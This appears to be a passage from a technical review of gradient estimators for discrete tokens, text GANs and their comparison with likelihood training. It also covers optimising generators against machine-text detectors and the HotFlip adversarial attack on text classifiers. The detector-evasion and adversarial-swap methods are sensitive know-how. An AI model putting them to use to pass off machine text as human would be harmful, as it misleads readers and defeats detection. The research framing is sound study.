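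Subtracting a baseline corrects this for B. It leaves the average unchanged because the baseline multiplies a vector, the sampled token minus the probabilities, that averages to zero. Bengio and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest variance for units with two outcomes. It is an average of the losses that gives more weight to outcomes with larger gradient vectors. The same calculation for these three tokens gives 0.41, which results in lower variance than a natural choice of baseline, the average score of 0.71.

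For one token from a vocabulary of three, training would need about 280 samples without a baseline, 160 with a baseline of 0.71 and 16 with a baseline of 0.41 to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient's length.

In practice the scores of all possible outcomes are unknown, so the baseline has to come from the samples. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used a moving average of past rewards, along with large batches of texts. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) draws several responses to the same prompt and sets each one's baseline to the mean reward of the others. Excluding the response keeps the baseline independent of it, as Williams's proof requires. GRPO, the method that *RealGen* used for images, also compares each sample with the mean of its group.

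For a whole text, log p is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the estimate multiplies one score by a sum over all positions. Williams described this version for tasks where the reward comes only at the end. If the detector rejects a text of 300 words because of one odd phrase, REINFORCE makes all 300 words less likely, and which words mattered becomes clear only by comparing many texts. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample. One remedy is to reward each token. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a discriminator that scores a sentence after every word, but a detector that scores only complete texts does not provide these intermediate scores.

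### Relaxation and Gumbel-softmax

A relaxation leaves out the choice of token and gives the detector a weighted mixture of embeddings. If e(j) is the embedding of token j, the input at that position becomes

e(π) = Σ π_j e(j)

In the example, the mixture is 0.7 times the embedding of A, plus 0.2 times that of B and 0.1 times that of C. This is the vector of probabilities multiplied by the embedding table. When one token has all the probability, the mixture equals that token's ordinary embedding. A small change in a logit produces a small change in the detector's input, so backpropagation works as it does for pixels. Guo and colleagues used such mixtures to search for adversarial texts.

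The disadvantage is that the detector scores an input that no text can produce. Suppose two words have embeddings of −1 and +1, and the detector's score for an embedding e is e². Both words score 1, but an even mixture of them has an embedding of 0 and scores 0. Training on mixtures therefore pushes both probabilities towards one half and the score towards zero. When the generator outputs a real word, however, the score is still 1. The correct gradient was zero throughout, because a real word scores 1 whatever the probabilities are.

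*Soft-Di[M]O* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on this error. The mixture's score differs from the average score of real tokens by at most half the detector's maximum curvature times the variance of the embeddings. For e² the curvature is 2, and for an even mixture the variance is 1, so the limit is 1, which equals the gap in the example. If one word has a probability of 0.99, the variance falls to 0.04 and so does the gap. Mixtures are therefore safe where the model is almost certain of the next token, but misleading where several tokens are plausible.

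Jang and colleagues reduced the error by making each mixture resemble a sample. They started from an exact way of sampling, which adds a random number g_i to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Each g_i equals −log(−log u) for a fresh random u between 0 and 1, and follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Picking the largest sum is still a jump, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax:

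y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

The detector receives the mixture with weights y_i. The random numbers do not depend on the generator's parameters, so they do not block the gradient. The same is true of the random input z in an image GAN.

The temperature τ sets how close the mixture comes to a single token. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their random numbers are 0.37, 2.25 and −0.19. Adding each random number to the natural log of its probability gives 0.01, 0.64 and −2.49, so an exact sample would be B, which has the largest sum. At a temperature of 10 the weights in the mixture are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.27, which is nearly even. At 1 they are 0.34, 0.63 and 0.03, and at 0.1 they are 0.002, 0.998 and almost zero.

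A low temperature therefore removes most of the bias but brings back the original problem. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights hardly respond to the logits unless two sums are almost equal, and then they respond very strongly. Most gradient estimates are close to zero and a few are huge, so their variance is high. Jang and colleagues usually began training at a high temperature and lowered it to a small value above zero.

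Long sequences make the bias harder to control. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) applies Gumbel-softmax to simulations in which each step depends on the one before. At a temperature of 1, the individual estimates agreed closely with one another, but their average moved further from the true gradient as the number of steps grew. Each step also depends on the one before in a language model that takes its own mixtures as input, so its bias probably grows with length too.

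To stop a model from forgetting old knowledge while it learns new tasks, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, had a language model generate a sequence of Gumbel-softmax mixtures. They fed each mixture back as the next input, so that a gradient could pass from the end of the sequence to a trainable prompt at the start. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) is closer to detector training. It trains a language model that generates speech as tokens, using a second network that estimates how well the intended words can be recovered from those tokens. Gumbel-softmax allows the gradient of that estimate to train the speech model directly, in place of the usual reinforcement learning.

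### Why a discriminator can recognise mixtures

In a GAN, the discriminator receives both real and generated text. A real token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. For the mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), they add up to only 0.54. A discriminator could learn to check this sum and separate real from generated text perfectly without learning anything about language. If it receives embeddings instead of probabilities, it can do much the same by checking whether each one matches an entry in the embedding table.

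The gradient from such a discriminator pushes the generator towards probabilities close to 0 and 1, which Lin and colleagues call "spiky" predictions. These satisfy the discriminator's rule even when the words don't form a sensible sentence. They also make the generator a poor language model, since real text often continues with a word other than the most likely one.

A frozen detector cannot learn the rule, because it no longer trains. But it has usually been trained only on real tokens, so its scores for mixtures may mean little, as with the detector that scored e².

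Discrete tokens cause the same problem in images. Some image generators output tokens that a decoder then turns into pixels, and Zhu and colleagues note that this had kept developers from using GAN losses on fast, one-step versions of these generators. Zhu and colleagues passed mixtures of embeddings to the discriminator, and the GAN training worked. Their best generator reached a Fréchet inception distance of 1.56 on a standard collection of photographs. This distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, and 1.56 was the best result for a one-step generator of this type.

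The mixtures caused little trouble with image tokens because these generators get almost all their randomness from a random starting sequence and then put most of the probability on a few tokens at each position. A language model instead gets its variety from sampling, so at many positions its probabilities are spread over more tokens. This success suggests that discreteness alone does not rule out adversarial training, and that spread-out probabilities are a large part of the difficulty for text.

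### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator gives the detector a real token but computes the gradient as if the input were a mixture. Bengio and colleagues named the method and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the forward pass, the model samples a token and the detector scores its embedding. In the backward pass, the detector's gradient skips the sampling step and continues into the probabilities. A discriminator therefore can't identify generated text by looking for mixtures, and a frozen detector receives only the kind of input it trained on.

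The gradient is still an approximation. Let g be the detector's gradient at the embedding of the sampled token, and let s_j be the product g · e(j) for each token j in the vocabulary. The estimate for token k's logit is

π_k · (s_k − Σ π_j s_j)

This is the exact formula above with s in place of the true scores f. The method predicts the score of every other token by extending a straight line from the sampled one, so each sample provides information about the whole vocabulary rather than the single score it provides in REINFORCE. The predictions are correct only if the detector's score changes linearly between words.

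For the detector that scores e², it does not. Suppose the word at +1 has a probability of 0.7 and the word at −1 has 0.3. The slope is 2 at the first word and −2 at the second, so the estimates for the first word's logit are 0.84 and −0.84. Their weighted average is 0.336, although the true gradient is zero. The mixture's gradient is also 0.336, so using a real token in the forward pass does not reduce the bias here. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the score were e² − 0.1e, the word at +1 would score 0.9 and the word at −1 would score 1.1, but the straight-through estimator would still, on average, make the better word less likely.

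Wang and Bui describe ReinMax, a 2023 refinement that in effect averages the slopes at the two words. For e², the slopes cancel and the estimate is correct on average. But the estimates are more scattered, with a standard deviation of 7.4 in a small test, compared with 2.7 for the basic straight-through estimator. Wang and Bui proposed two variants that reduced this scatter but increased the bias again.

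The approaches can also be combined. *Beyond ReinMax* describes REBAR, an earlier method that uses a Gumbel-softmax relaxation to build a baseline for REINFORCE, which lowers the variance and keeps the average correct. Lin and colleagues used the discriminator's gradient to predict the scores of sentences that differ from the sampled one by a single word, giving most weight to words with similar embeddings. Their method becomes REINFORCE when the prediction is restricted to very similar words, and the straight-through estimator when that restriction is removed.

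### How the estimators compare

| Method | Bias | Variance | What it needs from the detector | What a backward pass must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | High, and grows with length | A score | The generator only |
| Plain mixture | Small only if the model is nearly certain | None from sampling | Gradients and a matching vocabulary | The detector and every generation step |
| Gumbel-softmax | Falls with the temperature | Rises as the temperature falls | Gradients and a matching vocabulary | The detector and every generation step |
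| Straight-through | Depends on how far the detector is from linear | Usually lower than REINFORCE | Gradients and a matching vocabulary | The detector and every generation step |

The difference shown in the last column affects how much memory training needs. With REINFORCE, the text is finished before the backward pass begins, so the generator can process all its tokens at once, as in ordinary training. To pass the gradient through the whole text, the other methods have to store the intermediate results of each generation step as well as those of the detector. Passing the gradient through only some of the steps saves memory. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) does this for models that refine a text as continuous vectors over many steps. It takes the gradient through one randomly chosen step and uses a trained network, the critic, to estimate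 how that step affects the final reward, so the memory needed does not depend on the number of steps.

Tests on images mostly favour the biased methods. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using random units to switch parts of the network on and off. The straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased estimator of the REINFORCE type. The unbiased estimator also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switching part than for the rest of the network. Jang and colleagues trained autoencoders that compress images of digits into 20 choices with ten options each. The loss was 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax, 110.6 with REINFORCE and 110.9 with the straight-through estimator. Wang and Bui ran a similar test in 2026, with eight choices of 64 options each, but did not include REINFORCE. The test loss was 115.5 for the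 basic straight-through estimator, 106.0 for a version that adds Gumbel noise, 103.4 for ReinMax and 102.8 for the better of their own variants.

For text the order was different. Lin and colleagues trained a GAN on news sentences with each method and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. It was 72 with REINFORCE, 116 with the straight-through estimator and 6,369 with Gumbel-softmax. Guessing uniformly from the whole vocabulary would have given about 5,300, so the Gumbel-softmax model predicted real text worse than chance. Lin and colleagues attribute its result to bias and spiky predictions. On a separate measure of how far generated sentences were from real ones, REINFORCE again did best, with 0.0181, followed by Gumbel-softmax with 0.0218 and the straight-through estimator with 0.0449.

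The different roles of the tokens probably explain much of the reversal. In the autoencoders, the discrete choices are an internal code, and the network that reads them trains along with the network that produces them. The reading network can adapt to mixtures and has no real codes to compare them with, whereas a text discriminator can compare them with real tokens. Text also has far more options, although this should make REINFORCE less reliable too.

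In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient-based methods on a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters. This type of model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Instead of a detector, they used a frozen reward model, which scores the quality of a response, but the mathematical problem is the same. At each step they adjusted the logits to raise the reward, using plain mixtures, the straight-through estimator or a blend of the two. The blend relies more on the mixture where the model is confident and more on a real token where it is uncertain.

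The table gives averages over three sets of prompts. Each method produced four responses per prompt, and the reward is that of the best one. The temperature is the sampling temperature, and a higher value makes the choice of tokens more random. The rating comes from a separate language model that was not used in the optimisation.

| Method | Reward at temperature 0.1 | Reward at temperature 0.7 | Rating at 0.1 | Rating at 0.7 |
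|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 1.08 | 3.25 | 3.81 | 4.03 |
| Plain mixture | 2.07 | 3.90 | 3.94 | 4.07 |
| Straight-through | 3.11 | 3.53 | 4.03 | 4.05 |
| Blend | 3.23 | 4.02 | 4.07 | 4.09 |

All three gradient methods raised the reward. The straight-through estimator did clearly better than mixtures at the low temperature but worse at the high one, perhaps because tokens sampled more randomly lie further from the mixture whose gradient the estimator uses. The separate ratings rose much less, especially at the high temperature, so part of the gain in reward may reflect quirks of the reward model. When Tejaswi and colleagues took more than four gradient steps at each stage, the ratings dropped sharply.

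They also tested a model whose vocabulary only partly matched that of the reward model. Detectors often have this problem because they use different tokenizers from the generators. Tokens missing from the reward model's vocabulary had an embedding of zero and contributed no gradient. Even with a 45% overlap, mixtures raised the best reward on one set of prompts from 1.77 to 2.72, and the blend raised it to 2.80.

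In a final experiment, Tejaswi and colleagues trained the language model on gradient-guided responses and compared this with a version of GRPO that used only the reward model's scores. After the same number of training steps, the gradient-guided method reached a reward up to 70% higher. But it was faster in running time in only one of four settings, because every backward pass through the reward model takes extra computation.

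## Text GANs and why likelihood training beat them

Most work on text GANs dates from 2016 to 2020. Developers kept training language models by maximum likelihood, and the large gains came from bigger models and more data. The GAN work is still relevant because it tested the usual explanation for slow progress on text, that the gradient from the discriminator to the generator is blocked. Researchers found several ways to train a text generator on a discriminator's output, so they could check whether text GANs did well without that obstacle.

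### Exposure bias

In maximum likelihood training, a language model predicts each token of a real text from the real tokens before it. When it writes, it has to continue its own output, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. If 1% of its tokens are such mistakes, a 100-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and every token after a mistake depends on it. Researchers call this mismatch between training and writing exposure bias, and many blamed it for the repetitive or incoherent text that models produced at the time.

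One early remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some real tokens in the training prefixes with the model's own. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) cites a finding that this method is inconsistent, meaning that it is not guaranteed to reach the true distribution even with unlimited data. Another remedy is to score whole generated texts. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a poem or a conversation, but a discriminator can learn such a score from examples. A GAN's generator also trains on its own output, so the mismatch does not arise.

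### SeqGAN

SeqGAN was, as far as Yu and colleagues knew, the first GAN for sequences of discrete tokens. Its generator is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Its discriminator judges only finished texts. Training has five steps:

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood on real text.
2. Let it write a set of texts, and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
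3. Let the generator write another text, and estimate a reward for each of its tokens.
4. Make tokens with high rewards more likely, using the REINFORCE rule.
5. After one or more such updates, retrain the discriminator on fresh generated texts and an equal number of real ones, then return to step 3.

The discriminator can't score half a sentence, so the third step has it score completed versions instead. Suppose the generator has written "The committee voted to" and then chooses "postpone". The system finishes the sentence several times from that point by sampling from the generator. If the discriminator gives four of these completions, called rollouts, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 of being real, the reward for "postpone" is the average, 0.4. This gives each token its own reward, which plain REINFORCE does not, but it takes a lot of computation. A text of 20 tokens with four rollouts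 per token needs 77 scores from the discriminator, four for each of the first 19 tokens and one for the finished text.

Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. They used a recurrent network with random weights, which they called the oracle, to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as the "real" text. They then measured the average negative log-probability of each generator's output under the oracle, where lower is better. It was 8.74 for SeqGAN, 8.99 for scheduled sampling and 9.04 for maximum likelihood. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge 60 short poems. The experts judged 42% of the likelihood model's poems to be human work, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 60% of the real ones.

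Training was delicate. When the generator received many updates between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator fell behind and gave it misleading rewards.

### Relaxations and word vectors

Other models kept the discriminator's gradient by not choosing a single token at each position. TextGAN (2017) gives its discriminator a weighted mixture of word embeddings, with the weights sharpened so that most of the mixture comes from one word. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) lists results in which TextGAN suffered almost complete mode collapse, producing sentences that were nearly copies of one another. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues wrote in 2019 that GANs that sampled real tokens had generally been more successful than those that used relaxations such as this mixture.

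A generator can also work without outputting probabilities. *End-to-End Differentiable GANs for Text Generation* (Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2020) represented each word by a fixed, pretrained vector and had the generator output a vector at every step. The discriminator takes these vectors directly, so the gradient passes back to the generator as it does with pixels. The discriminator used a loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

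This model trained more stably than earlier text GANs and outperformed them without likelihood pretraining, but it still did worse than maximum likelihood. Kumar and Tsvetkov suggest that this is because text generators work word by word, text requires different network designs, and the Wasserstein distance means something different for text than for images. The result suggests that the blocked gradient is not the full explanation, since this generator had a gradient all the way through and still fell short. Discreteness may still contribute, because real words occupy only a few thousand exact points in the space of vectors, and a discriminator might recognise generated text by its small deviations from those points, as it can with mixtures.

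### Comparing quality and diversity together

Many early papers reported that their GANs wrote better sentences than a model trained by maximum likelihood. Caccia and colleagues showed that most of these comparisons did not measure diversity. A model that only repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score when each sentence is scored on quality alone, and GANs are prone to mode collapse.

SeqGAN's oracle test is flawed because it penalises every odd sentence a model generates but not the absence of good ones. It averages −log p(x) over generated texts, where p is the oracle's probability. Maximum likelihood instead minimises the average of −log q(x) over real texts, where q is the model's probability. This heavily penalises the model for any real text to which it assigns almost no probability, so the model spreads its probability widely.

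A likelihood model can make the same trade without further training by lowering its sampling temperature, the number it divides its scores by before applying softmax. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at 2. In samples Caccia and colleagues give from a model trained on news, the grammar broke down at a temperature of 2. At 1 the sentences were grammatical but often made little sense overall, and at 0.7 they were good and varied. At 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

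On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, the likelihood model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74 and the 6.91 of the best GAN in the comparison. Lowering only the sampling temperature was enough to beat every GAN. The model scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, even though it repeated a single sequence at 0.001.

To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues generated text from each one at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gave each model a curve instead of a single point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is better whichever balance of the two a user prefers.

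The comparison used two pairs of measures, each with one for quality and one for diversity. In the first pair, BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in generated sentences also occur in real text. Self-BLEU compares generated sentences with one another, so a high value means low diversity. The second pair measures more global properties of the text, using two language models. One is trained on real text and scores the generated sentences for quality. The other is trained on the generated sentences and scores real text, which it predicts poorly if those sentences leave out much of what people write.

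The table gives results on news sentences for sequences of up to four words. LeakGAN is a variant of SeqGAN in which the discriminator also passes some of its internal features to the generator.

| Source of the text | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SeqGAN | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| TextGAN | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| LeakGAN | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

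The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both quality and diversity. The table is inconclusive for SeqGAN, since the likelihood model has better quality but lower diversity. The curves show that maximum likelihood was better than every GAN trained by reinforcement learning, including SeqGAN, across the whole range and on both pairs of measures. It also beat the best GAN trained without reinforcement learning. One related method, cooperative training, matched it on the artificial data but not on real text.

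Poor tuning does not explain why GANs did worse than likelihood training. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the most useful features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations of it, against about 50 for the likelihood model. The best GAN configurations had long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so adversarial training had changed them least.

Caccia and colleagues also found out why the earlier GAN results had looked so good. The generator's entropy (the spread of its probabilities) dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Part of what the GANs had learned was equivalent to lowering the temperature, but earlier studies had compared them with likelihood models sampled at a temperature of 1. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulty of training GANs.

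The measures are imperfect. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a simple model that predicts each word from only the previous four. Its BLEU score was almost identical to that of real text, although its sentences were very poor. They also point out that scores from language models may favour generators trained in the same way as the scorer. Neither problem makes the early claims for GANs more credible, because those claims mostly relied on BLEU or the oracle test.

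### ScratchGAN and ColdGANs

Two later systems came closer. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built ScratchGAN, which uses no likelihood training. Its discriminator scores the text after every word, so the generator gets useful rewards even early in training, when a whole sentence would be an obvious fake. The reward for a word is 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text so far is real. Each word also gets credit for the rewards of later words, at a discount.

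The largest improvement came from large batches, which reduce the noise in REINFORCE. Regularising the discriminator to stop it memorising the real sentences also helped a lot. Training was stable, with no collapse in 50 runs from different random starting points. Several other ideas failed, including a Wasserstein loss with straight-through gradients.

On almost 4 million sentences from Wikipedia, ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a Fréchet distance computed from sentence embeddings, which is more sensitive to the overall content of sentences than to word order. But on news sentences, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood. Perplexity favours the model trained to minimise it, though a gap this large also reflects real defects. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues acknowledge that ScratchGAN's sentences were not always grammatical, and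 the language-model scores suggested that they were less diverse.

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) reported the first text GAN to beat maximum likelihood across the whole quality-diversity curve. They first sampled summaries of news articles from one generator at different temperatures, trained a discriminator on each set, and tested it on the others. The table shows the average probability each discriminator gave that a text was human-written.

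| Generated texts used in training | Human text | Generated at temperature 0 | Generated at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Temperatures 0 and 1, and random words | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Each of the first two discriminators recognised the kind of generated text it had trained on but mistook the other kind for human writing. This is a serious problem for a GAN that samples at a temperature of 1, because its discriminator misjudges the generator's most probable texts, which are the ones people want from a summariser. Sampling at 1 also picks an improbable word every few steps, which spoils many of the texts the GAN explores.

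Scialom and colleagues therefore sampled more cautiously during training. They combined low temperatures with nucleus sampling, a method from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a fixed share of the probability. To keep the gradient estimate correct for the original generator, they weighted each text by its probability at a temperature of 1 divided by its probability under cautious sampling, so a text that cautious sampling made twice as likely counted half as much.

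They tested this on writing questions about a passage and on summarising news. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100, measured against human-written questions and summaries. T5-small and BART are pretrained language models with 60 million and 400 million parameters.

| Model and training | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 15.94 |
| T5-small, then a GAN at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 |
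| T5-small, then ColdGAN | 20.55 | 16.86 |
| BART, maximum likelihood | 22.68 | 17.87 |
| BART, then ColdGAN | 23.05 | 18.17 |

ColdGAN training improved the model, while ordinary GAN training made it worse. Three English speakers also rated BART's questions from 1 to 5. ColdGAN training raised their fluency score from 3.80 to 4.36, above the 3.66 for questions written by people, but their score for answerability fell from 4.11 to 4.01.

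The gains from ColdGAN training were small compared with those from a better model. On question generation, moving from T5-small to BART with maximum likelihood alone added 3.0 points, while ColdGAN training added 0.9 to T5-small and 0.4 to BART. ColdGANs also start from models that have already had full likelihood training, so they supplement it rather than replace it.

Scialom and colleagues found signs of exposure bias. The ColdGAN's advantage grew with the length of the text, and discriminators recognised generated text more easily as it got longer. But accumulated mistakes were only part of what made the text detectable, because a discriminator still did well when the generator had a real prefix at every step and supplied only the next token.

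### Turning a discriminator into a better likelihood

In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue that text GANs had little to offer even in principle. They accept that discrete tokens are an obstacle, but note that text GANs remained less successful than image GANs even after researchers found ways around it.

Their first premise is that a language model gives the exact probability of any text, as the product of its probabilities for each token. This calculation is often hard for images, and a major attraction of GANs is that they don't need it, but that advantage disappears for text.

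The second premise is that anyone who can tell a model's output from real text can use that ability to improve the model's likelihood. Let f(x) be a distinguisher's score for a text x, between 0 and 1, with high scores for texts that look generated. Its advantage a is the average score on generated text minus the average on real text. Now define a new model that makes suspicious texts less likely:

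q′(x) = q(x) · e^(−a·f(x)) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that the log loss of q′ (its average −log probability for real texts) is at least a²/2 lower than that of q.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of a model's texts but only 10% of real ones, and f is 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The advantage is 0.2, so the new model multiplies the probability of every text with the phrase by e^(−0.2), about 0.82, and then rescales. The phrase now occurs in 26% of its texts. The log loss falls by 0.036, more than the guaranteed 0.02. Repeating the step lowers both the loss and the advantage further.

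The third premise is that the model family can represent q′. In a neural network with a softmax output, f can be added to the last layer as a feature with weight −a. If the family is rich enough to contain this larger network, no distinguisher can have any advantage against a model with the lowest possible loss, because adding the distinguisher would lower the loss further. Maximum likelihood therefore removes the differences that a discriminator could find, with no need to train one. The reverse also holds under mild conditions. If another model has a lower loss, the ratio of the two models' probabilities provides a distinguisher.

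Computing Z for whole texts is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this by working one token at a time. Their distinguisher sees a real prefix followed by either the real next token or a generated one, so each sum covers only the vocabulary. They prove that repeated corrections of this kind lead to a model whose text the available distinguishers can hardly tell from real text, and that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially.

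This version covers only one generated token after a real prefix, but a detector reads many generated tokens in a row. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend the result to any window of k generated tokens. They prove that if a large enough recurrent network minimises the ordinary next-token loss, no distinguisher of limited size can reliably tell such a window of its text from real text. The required network size grows polynomially with k and does not depend on document length. But their bound on computing time grows at least exponentially with k, and the proof assumes that training finds the minimum.

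De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that the REINFORCE gradient is, on average, exactly the likelihood gradient if the reward for a generated text is p_data(x)/p_g(x), its probability among real texts divided by its probability under the generator. The best possible discriminator gives this ratio as D/(1 − D), where D is its output. A GAN with a perfect discriminator and this reward would therefore be doing maximum likelihood training, but with noisy estimates of the gradient instead of a direct calculation.

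### When the model cannot fit the data

The argument requires models and distinguishers of similar power. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with a model of human ages that must spread probability evenly between 0 and some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person alive at the time of writing, because any lower value would give that person's age zero probability. The fitted model then puts about 17% of people over 100, which is obviously wrong. A model with a maximum below 100 would be much harder to distinguish from the real distribution, although its likelihood is zero.

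For text, such errors can grow with length. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that when no model in the family matches the real distribution, likelihood training can settle on a model whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text, even if the family contains a good approximation. They prove that no other loss that adds up errors token by token can avoid this. If the family contains the true distribution, the error bound does not depend on length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) concludes that the build-up of errors seen in practice probably isn't a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

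Rohatgi and colleagues also describe an estimator that avoids the growth in error. Like a GAN, it solves a min-max problem, so adversarial training might help when models are too small for their data. But they consider this estimator computationally impractical. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can stop the error from growing with length for a simple family of models. The small recurrent networks of 2016 to 2019 were the kind of model a GAN might have helped, but GANs still did worse than likelihood training. This possible advantage probably shrank as language models grew.

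### When the output departs from the trained model

The guarantee covers text sampled from the full trained distribution. *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021) notes that developers rarely sample this way because the result is often incoherent. They use nucleus sampling or top-k sampling instead. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, top-2 sampling changes these to 0.78, 0.22 and 0. Over 50 such choices, the generator would never produce the third token, but real text would lack it only 0.5% of the time.

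People hardly notice such absences, but classifiers can detect them. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared top-k, nucleus and unrestricted sampling. It found that improvements in sampling had mainly made text more convincing to people, while introducing statistical oddities that made automatic detection easy. The low temperatures with which maximum likelihood models beat the early GANs on quality introduce the same kind of oddity.

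Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, moves the output further from the original data. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares continuations of the same human-written openings and finds that detectors flag those from post-trained models more often than those from base models. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) also reports that base-model text looks human to detectors. This fits the claim that likelihood training already removes much of what a detector could find. But detectors may also miss base-model text because developers trained them mostly on text from assistants. The discriminators in the ColdGAN study failed in the same way on text unlike their training examples.

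### When the aim is to pass one detector

Detectors flag some human text, so they would also flag some text from a generator that reproduced human writing perfectly. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag 5% of that generator's texts. Likelihood training does not push the share flagged below this, whereas training the generator on the detector's loss could bring it close to zero by teaching the generator to avoid whatever the detector flags, including things that people write.

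Likelihood training also gives little weight to small telltale signs. In the example of the phrase found in 30% of generated texts and 10% of real ones, fully correcting its frequency would lower the log loss by 0.12 per text. A 500-token text at a perplexity of 20 has a total log loss of about 1,500, so the correction would reduce the loss by less than 0.01%. Training that has nearly converged could easily leave the phrase in place. A detector that relies on the phrase would produce a much stronger training signal against it.

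A generator may be able to pass a detector without producing more human-like text. In the ColdGAN study, lowering the generator's sampling temperature from 1 to 0 raised one discriminator's average probability of "human" from 0.23 to 0.76, close to the 0.79 it gave human-written summaries. The generator's weights stayed the same, and its output only became more predictable.

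## Changing a single text by following a classifier's gradient

An attacker who only wants to alter one existing text does not need a generator, so there is no sampling step to block the gradient. The classifier's gradient gives a direction in which to move each token's embedding, but the new embedding must belong to a real token, and only some tens of thousands of points in the embedding space do.

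There are two main ways to change a text using a classifier's gradient. One uses the gradient to rank possible token replacements. The other describes a distribution over texts with continuous parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent. Most of the experiments target classifiers of news, reviews or sentence pairs rather than detectors of machine text, but the calculation is the same for any network that turns tokens into a label.

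### Ranking swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier whose tokens are single characters. Suppose the character at one position has the embedding e, the gradient of the loss at that position is g, and a possible replacement has the embedding e′. The predicted change in the loss is

Δℓ ≈ (e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This first-order approximation is the same straight-line prediction that the straight-through estimator relies on. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give g at every position, and each candidate then requires only one dot product. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single swaps, so testing them all directly would take 13,800 forward passes.

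To combine several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step. They recomputed the gradient after every swap and scored each sequence of swaps by the sum of its predicted changes. On news articles sorted into four topics, the attack succeeded on 98% of texts. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. People's accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the originals to 85.7% on the altered texts.

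The method was also fast enough to produce examples while the classifier was training. Training on these examples reduced the attack's success rate to 69%. Training with noise added to the embeddings reduced it only to 87%, perhaps because noisy embeddings do not correspond to any real character.

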